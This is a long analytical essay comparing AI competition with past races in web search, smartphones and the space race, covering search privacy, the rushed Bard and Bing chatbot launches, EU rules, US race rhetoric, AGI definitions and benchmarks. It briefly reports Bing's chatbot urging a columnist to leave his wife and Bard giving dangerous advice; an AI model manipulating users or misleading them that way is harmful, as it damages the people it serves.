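Within days, The New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people with the surname Arnold. Her other searches included "numb fingers" and "60 single men". AOL took the file down, apologised and dismissed two employees, and its chief technology officer resigned. But others had already copied the data, so AOL could not recall it the way Samsung later recalled its phones.

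The same problem makes it harder to help Google's competitors. In July 2026, the European Commission specified which search data Google must share under the Digital Markets Act and made AI chatbots that search the web eligible to receive it. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, Google must leave out search histories, timestamps and rare or lengthy queries, and competitors must pass an independent audit before receiving any data. These precautions would make it much harder to identify someone like Arnold, but they also remove the unusual searches that smaller search engines see least often. Google has appealed, and Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) describes user privacy as one of the issues in the case.

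### Competing to keep data for less time

At the time of the AOL release, Google kept its search records indefinitely. In March 2007, it promised to make them anonymous after 18 to 24 months. European data protection authorities asked why it needed them for so long, and the largest search companies then began announcing shorter retention periods.

| Date | Company | When it would make search records anonymous |
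|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | Google | After 18 months |
| July 2007 | Microsoft | After 18 months |
| July 2007 | Yahoo | After 13 months |
| September 2008 | Google | After 9 months for IP addresses |
| December 2008 | Yahoo | After 3 months for most records |
| January 2010 | Microsoft | After 6 months for IP addresses |
| April 2011 | Yahoo | After 18 months |

Competition probably helped shorten the time search companies kept user data, because journalists could easily compare the number of months. But the companies were also responding to regulators, who recommended a maximum of six months in April 2008. That December, Microsoft said it would accept six months if its competitors did. It apparently did not expect to win enough users to make moving first worthwhile.

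The number of months is also a poor measure of how well a company protected its users. An IP address identifies an internet connection and, in the form then in general use, consists of four numbers. After nine months, Google removed only the last number, which left 256 possible addresses. Microsoft planned to delete the whole address, but even that would not have protected Arnold, because reporters had found her through her search terms.

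Competition pushed Yahoo to promise the shortest retention period in 2008, but its share of American searches kept falling. Competition then pushed it back to 18 months in 2011, when it said the competitive landscape had changed and it needed the data to offer more personal services. Few people seem to have chosen a search engine by how long it kept their data, whereas every search company could use more data to improve its results or sell advertisements.

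### Paid results and unwanted links

Some early search engines mixed paid results with ordinary ones. The consumer group Commercial Alert complained about this to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2001. In June 2002, the FTC sent search companies a letter saying they should clearly distinguish paid placements from other results. It cited a survey in which 60% of American internet users did not know that some search engines took such payments. The letter was only advice, although the FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers.

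Google already labelled its advertisements and kept them apart from its main results, and it presented this as a reason to trust the company. Here, a competitor's higher standard was also good for business. But once Google dominated search, it had less to fear from users who disliked its advertisements. In 2013, the FTC wrote again to Google, Bing, Yahoo and others because paid results had become harder to tell from ordinary ones. Some companies had made the background shading so faint that many people could miss it. A less visible label can bring in more clicks, and users won't leave over advertisements they don't notice.

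Search results can also hurt people who are not using the search engine. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, objected that searching his name brought up 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property to pay a debt he had since settled. In May 2014, the EU's highest court ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. The search engine must weigh the request against the public's interest in finding the information. The original page stays online, and people can still find it with other search terms.

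Google opened a request form within weeks, and Microsoft followed in July. Over the first five years, Google removed a little under half of the links people asked it to remove. No search engine had much reason to offer this right on its own, because its users want complete results and the person who benefits may never use that search engine. The ruling also applied to Google's competitors, so none of them could gain users in Europe by refusing requests. Critics objected that the ruling left private companies to decide what the public could find, though people can appeal to a data protection authority or a court.

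### Chatbots in search

Google had built a chatbot called Meena by 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, and Google opened its own, Bard, to some users in March.

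Google changed its review process. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the company proposed a "green lane" that would shorten the assessment of possible harms. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) says Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, set out to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to give up their usual caution. According to Communications Today, he told them to fast-track AI projects, though some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

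Google employees tested Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its scuba diving advice could lead to serious injury or death, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Two reviewers recommended blocking the launch. Jen Gennai, who ran their group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to two people familiar with the process. She replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether experiments went ahead, and that she had added some risks to their document. Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* quotes Google's explanation that senior leaders had approved a "limited experimental launch" with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

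Microsoft ethics specialists warned in 2022 that a chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In March 2023, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term because it started first. Microsoft laid off the remaining members of one of its ethics teams that month, but said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics issues.

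Many of these claims come from unnamed employees, some of whom had lost an internal argument. But reporters also saw Schillace's email and heard a recording in which Gennai described Walker's instructions. The evidence that Google hurried its reviews because of ChatGPT is good. The evidence about Microsoft is more mixed, because the company had begun to break up its ethics team in October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and its chief executive had decided that summer to put AI into all its products.

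Both chatbots soon embarrassed their makers. In a Google demonstration in February, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, according to Tercek's *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*. The same month, Bing's chatbot produced messages declaring love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, and urging him to leave his wife. Microsoft limited conversations to five questions and answers because long ones were more likely to go wrong, but later relaxed the limit.

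Investors punished Google for a visible mistake, but Google still released Bard six weeks later. Their reaction may even have added to the pressure on Google to show that it could compete with Microsoft. In July 2023, the head of Google's British business advised people to check Bard's answers with Google's search engine and said Bard was not really the place to look for specific information (Fortune, 2023).

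Schillace's prediction has not held up well in search. Microsoft launched its chatbot before Google, but Bing's worldwide share rose by less than one percentage point in 2023, according to the web-traffic firm StatCounter.

### Europe's rules for AI assistants

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections, children, health and basic rights. They must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. These duties apply to search engines that the European Commission designates. It designated Google Search and Bing in April 2023, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023). Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first set of designations* reports that an official said at the time that a chatbot linked to one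 of them would fall under the same rules.

In March 2024, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Microsoft about the risks of Bing's AI features, and in May it demanded internal documents that Microsoft had not supplied. *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) cites a suspicion that Bing had not dealt properly with false answers, deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Such a request is part of an investigation and does not establish that Microsoft broke the law.

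ChatGPT is a separate service, and the Commission did not designate it until 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's statement, reprinted in EACCNY's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply and can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide revenue if it does not.

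It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the rules, while a discussion of whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The Commission's statement partly supports this view, since the Commission claims the power to investigate related systems "where applicable".

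These duties do not automatically apply to other assistants that search the web. The Commission has designated only ChatGPT, Bing and Google Search as search engines, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Classifies ChatGPT As A Search Engine*. An assistant with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU can therefore give equally bad election advice without having to carry out the same risk assessment or audit.

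The Act also requires a designated service to assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. Microsoft added its chatbot to Bing before this duty applied. A company in the same position today would have to do the assessment first, but its own employees could write it, and outside auditors would usually see it only after launch.

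## How the three races are used in arguments about AI

Officials and company executives usually bring up the space race when they want the United States to spend more on AI, develop it faster or regulate it less. Investors think more about search and smartphones, because a few companies in those markets became very profitable. Antitrust officials cite the same two markets to argue that governments should act before one company dominates AI.

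### From Sputnik to the AI Action Plan

In July 2017, China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that year, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article in Transformer, an AI policy news site. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon sponsored an article in The Atlantic that called the contest at least as important as the space race.

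In Gulf News' *The next space race is artificial intelligence*, first published in 2017, John Allen and Amir Husain recalled Lyndon Johnson's warning that whoever won the space race would gain "total control" over the Earth. Allen was a retired general who had commanded the international force in Afghanistan, and Husain ran the AI company SparkCognition. They wanted more public money for research, more green cards for AI experts and a tax holiday for AI start-ups. They also wanted the government to consider competitiveness when it wrote AI rules, because American limits on exporting drones and encryption had let foreign suppliers take those markets.

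Allen sat on SparkCognition's board, so both men stood to gain from what they proposed. Their examples concern export limits, and a rule requiring companies to test their products may not have the same effect. Johnson's prediction had also turned out to be wrong. The United States agreed not to claim the Moon before it won the race there, and winning did not give it control of the Earth.

Other writers compared AI with the start of the space race, when the United States was behind. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations called for a surge of funding like the one that followed Sputnik. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

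Fear of China did not at first lead to lighter rules. President Biden's administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a year later Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. The publication Transformer says the release prompted fresh calls for deregulation.

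Three weeks later, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (The Washington Times, 2025). *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) describes the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to limit the risks of AI. In May, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI by saying that America would beat China through innovation and not "European style regulations" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson).

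The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July. Its first listed policy is removing "red tape and onerous regulation", but it also includes research on how to understand and control AI systems, better ways to evaluate them, and protection against biological threats. The plan is therefore less hostile to safety work than some speeches supporting it.

Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, went further in a memo to senior staff on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless the requirement is in a statute. He also wrote that moving too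 slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

Kennedy's goal for Apollo included the crew's safe return. Hegseth, by contrast, told his department to measure how quickly it develops AI and how many people adopt it. The department could do well on both measures with a system that makes dangerous mistakes.

### Investors, antitrust officials and the winner-take-most market

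If AI becomes a winner-take-most market, a company that spends too little now may never catch up, so losing money for several years can be a sensible investment. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Ravi Mhatre, the founder of the investment firm Lightspeed, on this risk: "In AI, you either own the frontier or get commoditized." A commoditised company sells something that customers can get just as well from anyone else, usually at a low profit.

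David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, applied similar reasoning to a whole country. He defined winning as a world that "consolidates around the American tech stack", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). A tech stack is the set of products, from chips to finished apps, that an AI service depends on. Google won with Android in a similar way, by getting other manufacturers to build on its system.

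Sacks's definition matters for trade policy. If winning means building a certain kind of AI first, the United States should keep its best chips away from China. If it means having the most customers, refusing to sell chips could help Chinese manufacturers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has used the second argument against export controls, which limit his company's sales.

Antitrust officials expect the same outcome as the investors but want to prevent it. In May 2023, Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, wrote in The New York Times that the internet companies of the mid-2000s had ended up with enormous power over important services, and that officials should not repeat the mistake with AI. In July 2024, American, British and EU competition authorities said in a joint statement that they had learned from other digital markets and wanted to deal with risks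 before the harm became irreversible. Judge Amit Mehta took a similar precaution in the Google search case by extending limits on default agreements to cover Gemini.

If the prediction is wrong, investors will lose money and regulators will have burdened companies that competition would have restrained anyway. The regulators' mistake would probably be easier to correct, since they can repeal an unnecessary rule. The search case took so long partly because Google was already dominant when the government sued.

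Technology companies have also cited the race with China to oppose antitrust action. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified in the Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025, Google warned that the Justice Department's proposed remedies in the search case would harm national security. Officials can therefore hear both that AI companies need room to compete with each other and that one of them must stay large enough to compete with China.

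### How companies promoted the race

Zuckerberg also told the senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. According to Transformer, this was an early example of a company using the race to oppose regulation. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, told Congress that talk of a race had won bipartisan support for faster development and helped to resist calls for stronger rules.

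Companies that sell to the military had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the President that "America Must Win the AI War". Similar language came from the chief executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company that won military contracts worth up to $10 billion.

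Companies also made the argument in writing in March 2025, when OpenAI and Google responded to the government's February request for suggestions for the Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's claim that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. OpenAI also wanted to train its models on copyrighted material, and warned that without such access "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI" (quoted in The Wire China).

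After the plan came out, many industries argued that serving their own interests would help win the race. Palantir called AI "the birthright" of the country that put a man on the Moon. The American Edge Project, a lobbying group funded by Meta according to Responsible Statecraft, declared "our moonshot moment". The White House also published praise from the National Mining Association, which said that coal plants were essential to leadership in AI, and from the trade association for soft-drink makers, whose industry has no clear connection to competition with China.

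The argument also works in person. Fortune (2026) reported that China came up in nearly every session of a March 2026 forum for technology executives and members of Congress. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

This is good evidence that companies promoted the race and would benefit if officials believed in it, but weaker evidence that they changed policy. Pentagon officials had their own reasons to worry about China, and some executives surely believed what they said. The race argument has also failed in Congress. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after a campaign that warned of losing to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July. In December, Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI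 laws in court.

The critics have interests as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has also funded OpenAI. Transformer names the foundation among the groups that shaped Biden's China policy. The foundation's role suggests that companies were not alone in wanting a race, since people worried about catastrophic risks from AI also argued that the United States had to stay ahead.

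Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did so in a widely read 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, and then started a hedge fund that invested in the chips and power plants he had called for. The fund suffered a "spectacular implosion" in the summer of 2026, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026). Its collapse is weak evidence about whether he was right about China, since an investor can lose money on a sound prediction by paying too much or borrowing too heavily.

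### Reasons to take the race seriously

An argument that suits a company can still be correct. A country at war needs to be better than its enemy, and improving on last year may not help. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), written for an Austrian foreign policy institute in cooperation with the defence ministry, describes AI as already important in combat. In February 2026, the American military used Maven, a system that included Anthropic's Claude, to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. In a test, 20 people using Maven worked as fast as a team of 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

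These figures measure how quickly planners chose targets, but not how often they chose the right ones. They also compare an army with AI to one without it. For the race with China, it would be more useful to know how much an army gains from having a slightly better model than its enemy. Späth thinks that frontier models could decide which of the two countries dominates, but that most other states can manage with models that are good enough.

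How long such an advantage lasts depends on where it comes from. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that if armies can easily adapt commercial AI, military uses will spread fast and being first will bring little advantage. If adapting it is hard, the leader could keep its advantage for longer. Even if military uses spread fast, a short lead may matter in cyber operations, because an attacker who finds a weakness a few weeks before the defender does can cause lasting damage.

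Supporters of racing also say that China will not slow down just because America does. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke dispute part of this in The Wire China. They saw no sign in 2025 of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. China's leaders seemed more interested in using AI throughout the economy, and many of their advisers doubted that AGI was close. Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to a House committee in April 2026, gave a similar account, though he noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article, so the two pieces are not independent evidence.

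Even if they are right about China's aims, Chinese companies might still overtake American ones during a pause, even without racing, if it lasted long enough. Whether a pause would be worth this risk depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with coming second, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

A public goal can also raise a lot of money. Congress increased NASA's budget more than fivefold between 1961 and 1965. The argument is weaker for AI, because companies already pay for most of its development. Meta said in the White House's collection that it was investing hundreds of billions of dollars in American infrastructure. Companies mainly want permits, electricity and lighter rules from the government.

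Public money could support safety work that companies neglect. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. They think ordinary safety rules have little chance of being adopted while politicians see them as a handicap in the race, so they propose tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy secure AI products. Developers of unsafe systems would lose tax benefits. The proposal could win political support, but companies would have an incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety research.

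Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has used the race to argue for both speed and restraint. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower progress but remained concerned about China's position. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its competitors did.

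Amodei's two positions are compatible if the leading companies have time to spare. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a narrow lead can take few precautions without risking that lead, so export controls that widen it could make more safety work possible. But the controls could also make China more hostile, which would reduce safety work. Coordination also raises a problem that the space race did not, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and a slower pace would also suit the companies that are already ahead.

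### Zero-sum thinking, weaker rules and neglected needs

In a zero-sum contest, one side can gain only what the other loses. The race to the Moon was close to zero-sum because only one country could land first, but most uses of AI are not. If a Chinese company developed a better way to detect cancer, American patients could benefit too. The economist Paul Krugman objected to zero-sum thinking about trade in his 1994 essay *Competitiveness*. He argued that countries, unlike rivals such as Coke and Pepsi, are also each other's customers and suppliers.

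Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that Western policymakers who see only a contest between two powers overlook cooperation already taking place elsewhere. The objection is convincing for medicine and trade, but much less so for cyberattacks and weapons, where one country's gain can be another's loss.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, writes about the pressure to regulate less. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He argues that this belief involves three false promises.

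Abiri first disputes that a lead in AI would last. The gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up its safety rules for an advantage that soon disappears. He also denies that deregulation speeds up innovation, arguing that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for investors. Finally, he argues that racing without safeguards makes a country less secure, because it would be more exposed to disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, later to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

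Abiri's claim about a lasting lead has good support, though a gap on public tests may not match the gap in secret military systems. His claim about innovation is less certain. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, and one of the reviews found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. This suggests that good rules need not make a country lose its lead, but not that they usually help. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, yet both companies also received generous government support. Whether his warning about security holds depends on which rules a government removes. Dropping checks on who can order dangerous DNA would be reckless, but speeding up permits for a power line would probably not affect biosecurity.

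A race can also draw attention away from needs that have nothing to do with winning. On the eve of the Apollo 11 launch in 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a protest at the launch site against spending so much on space while Americans went hungry. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, told him that he would call off the launch if doing so could solve such problems. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson argued that a Moon landing, unlike problems such as poor schools, was mainly a technical problem with a goal that people could agree on.

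Nelson's argument implies that cancelling an AI programme would not fix American schools, just as cancelling Apollo would not have. But it also implies that politicians who take Apollo as their model may prefer problems that engineers can solve, and spend less time on questions such as which workers should be compensated when AI replaces their jobs.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of an AI race may create one. If the United States invests more because it fears China, the Chinese government may see this as a threat and invest more too. American officials can then point to China's spending as proof that they were right. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe. Verity Harding similarly calls the idea of an AI arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly.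 CNAS's *Killer Apps* had already warned in 2019 that talk of an arms race carried its own risks.

Something like this happened during the early space race. After Sputnik, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 election campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had few intercontinental missiles and that the United States was ahead. Kennedy's government still built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union expanded its own force rapidly later in the decade.

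There is no comparably good evidence for AI. China published its plan for leadership in 2017, before most of the American statements described here. Chinese officials have also had real measures to respond to, especially the chip controls, so the effects of talk and policy are hard to separate. In their review of research on the idea of an "AI cold war", He and Heeks list self-reinforcing militarisation among the critics' objections, along with exaggerated claims about China's abilities and the commercial interests of technology firms. American AI companies would also still compete with each other for customers if nobody in Washington mentioned China.

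### Choosing a different comparison

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but none of the three races. Vermeer chose these cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Vermeer also wanted cases that differed from each other. He concluded that the best model depends on what kind of AI people build.

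| Technology | When its form of governance might suit AI |
|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | AI could do widespread harm, is expensive to build and use, and needs equipment that inspectors can monitor |
| The internet | AI poses little risk |
| Genetic engineering | AI is easy to obtain but could be very dangerous |
| Encryption | Governments should be cautious about using this model |

Vermeer's four cases all raise questions about how to control a technology, whereas the space race raises questions about how to get ahead. This is partly because of what each writer was looking for. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons while also setting up inspections, so a historian could use the same decades to argue for speed. Harding likewise uses the space race to argue for common rules. Vermeer also leaves out medicines and airliners, which companies can't sell until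 a regulator approves them. Those industries would tell us more about whether governments should license AI models in this way.

Theorists make a similar choice when they pick a game to represent AI. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that global competition in AI is less like a race than a "stag hunt", a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to chase rabbits should chase one too. A government that believes it is in a stag hunt should therefore try to build trust. In the five-round race described earlier, trust would not be enough, because a company could still gain by cutting corners while its rival played safe.

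In Roussel and colleagues' model, states are in a race when a catastrophe would be only slightly worse than losing, and in a stag hunt when it would be several times worse. Nobody has measured how bad such a catastrophe would be, so anyone who calls AI a race or a stag hunt is relying on a guess about it.

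## When a race has no defined finish

President Kennedy chose a finish line for the Moon race that his advisers thought the United States could reach first. No government or company has set a goal for AI that its rivals accept in the same way. The usual candidate, AGI, means different things to the companies trying to build it, and two of them once signed a contract that depended on it.

### How the Moon became the goal

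In 1959, NASA's planners were aiming for a crewed Moon landing, according to the agency. President Eisenhower would not pay for it. He wanted space projects to have military, scientific or technological worth of their own, and he thought a race to the Moon lacked such "intrinsic value", according to a NASA documentary history on the website The Black Vault.

On 20 April 1961, eight days after Yuri Gagarin's flight, Kennedy sent Vice President Johnson a one-page note, *Memorandum for Vice President* (Kennedy, 1961). He asked whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, an uncrewed landing or a crewed one. He also asked whether any other programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win", but not which programme would be the most useful.

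Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, answered in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*. Wernher von Braun, who ran the NASA centre that built its large rockets, gave his personal opinion in the letter *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961).

| Possible goal | Dryden on American chances | Von Braun on American chances |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in orbit with a crew | None | Not good |
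| Soft landing of instruments on the Moon | Soviet Union could do it already | "Sporting chance" |
| Crew around the Moon | A chance, by 1966 | "Sporting chance", in 1965 or 1966 |
| Crew on the Moon and back | A chance, perhaps in 1967 | "Excellent chance", in 1967 or 1968 |

Von Braun thought the United States had its best chance of winning with the hardest goal, a crewed Moon landing. The Soviet Union had a rocket that could put 14,000 pounds into orbit, so it was ahead on any goal that rocket could achieve. A crewed landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful, which neither country had. He also warned that the Soviet Union could send one man around the Moon as early as 1962 if it gave up the ability to abort the flight safely, which NASA's rules required. Giving up that ability would not have been enough to win a race to land there.

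Dryden pointed out that the United States already led in weather and communications satellites, which would benefit people all over the world. Kennedy could have declared a race in either field with a good chance of winning. But the report that recommended the landing argued that "man, not mere machines" captured the world's imagination, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo missions.

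NASA first aimed for a Moon landing in 1967. Its administrator, James Webb, suggested promising one by the end of the decade instead, which gave the agency two more years to solve any problems, according to *The NASA Position*. NASA later needed most of that time because of the Apollo 1 fire.

On 25 May 1961, in his *Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs*, Kennedy proposed "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to Earth" before the decade was out. Anyone with a television could tell whether this had happened, and even the Soviet Union did not dispute the result.

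A finish line can be a political choice. A US president could choose one for AI at any time, and would probably pick something that American companies were already about to achieve. It would be harder to find a result that impressed the rest of the world as much as the Moon landing did and that China would also recognise as the finish.

### Definitions of AGI and dates for its arrival

*Pathways to AGI*, by two researchers at Salford Business School (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), compares how AI companies define AGI. OpenAI defines it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google defines it as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and Microsoft says the term often means human performance at all tasks.

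A system that does accounting, programming and legal work better than people but cannot learn an unfamiliar board game might meet OpenAI's definition of AGI but not Microsoft's. Fletcher and Khan also note that none of these companies makes clear whether it is comparing AI with the best person at each task, an average person or one picked at random.

Academic definitions also disagree. François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of AI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argues that a developer can get a high score on a familiar task by using enough training data. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) require AGI to match the most competent people in every kind of thinking.

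Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on the definition.

| What forecasters had to date | Who answered | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | Users of Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI better than people at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), spring 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
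| Machines able to take over every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Metaculus forecasts for two sets of tests are about four years apart, and the harder set includes assembling a model car with robotic arms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which wording has an even larger effect. The survey's estimates for when machines will be better than people at every task and when they will be able to do every job are 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do the first should also be able to do the second.

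Different people answered, so different definitions do not explain all the disagreement. FRI's experts also put only an 80% chance on AGI arriving before 2100, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. FRI asked them whether most members of its panel would agree by then that AGI existed. This is a sensible way to settle a forecast, but it makes the finish line depend on a vote, which a government could ignore if it disliked the result.

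### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. The board could therefore have cut off Microsoft, its largest investor, by declaring that OpenAI had succeeded, and Microsoft had a strong reason to dispute such a declaration.

The two companies later tried to make the test more objective. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as AI systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but a popular chatbot could pass this test by selling advertising, while a system that cured several diseases at a loss would fail it.

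Fletcher and Khan ask how anyone would decide which profits an AI system had generated. They also think such a threshold may reward delay or vagueness about what a system can do. Elon Musk had the opposite incentive in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He claimed that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that came after AGI, so it had less to lose from the panel's decision. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026, after years of trying to define AGI with billions of dollars at stake, the companies stopped tying these payments to it. The payments now continue until 2030, up to a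 fixed total, whatever OpenAI's technology achieves.

### Benchmarks as temporary finish lines

A benchmark, a standard set of test problems, gives AI companies a short race with a visible end. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best models. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported this as *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

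In June 2026, Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. A company that had trained its models to match the old answers would have been pursuing the wrong goal.

Competition continued after Tier 4 fell. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 less than three weeks after Astra came out, and the new Claude model took first place on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. OpenAI turned to mathematical research. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and warned that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. Nobody can give such work a single score, because mathematicians will need months to judge which results are correct and which matter.

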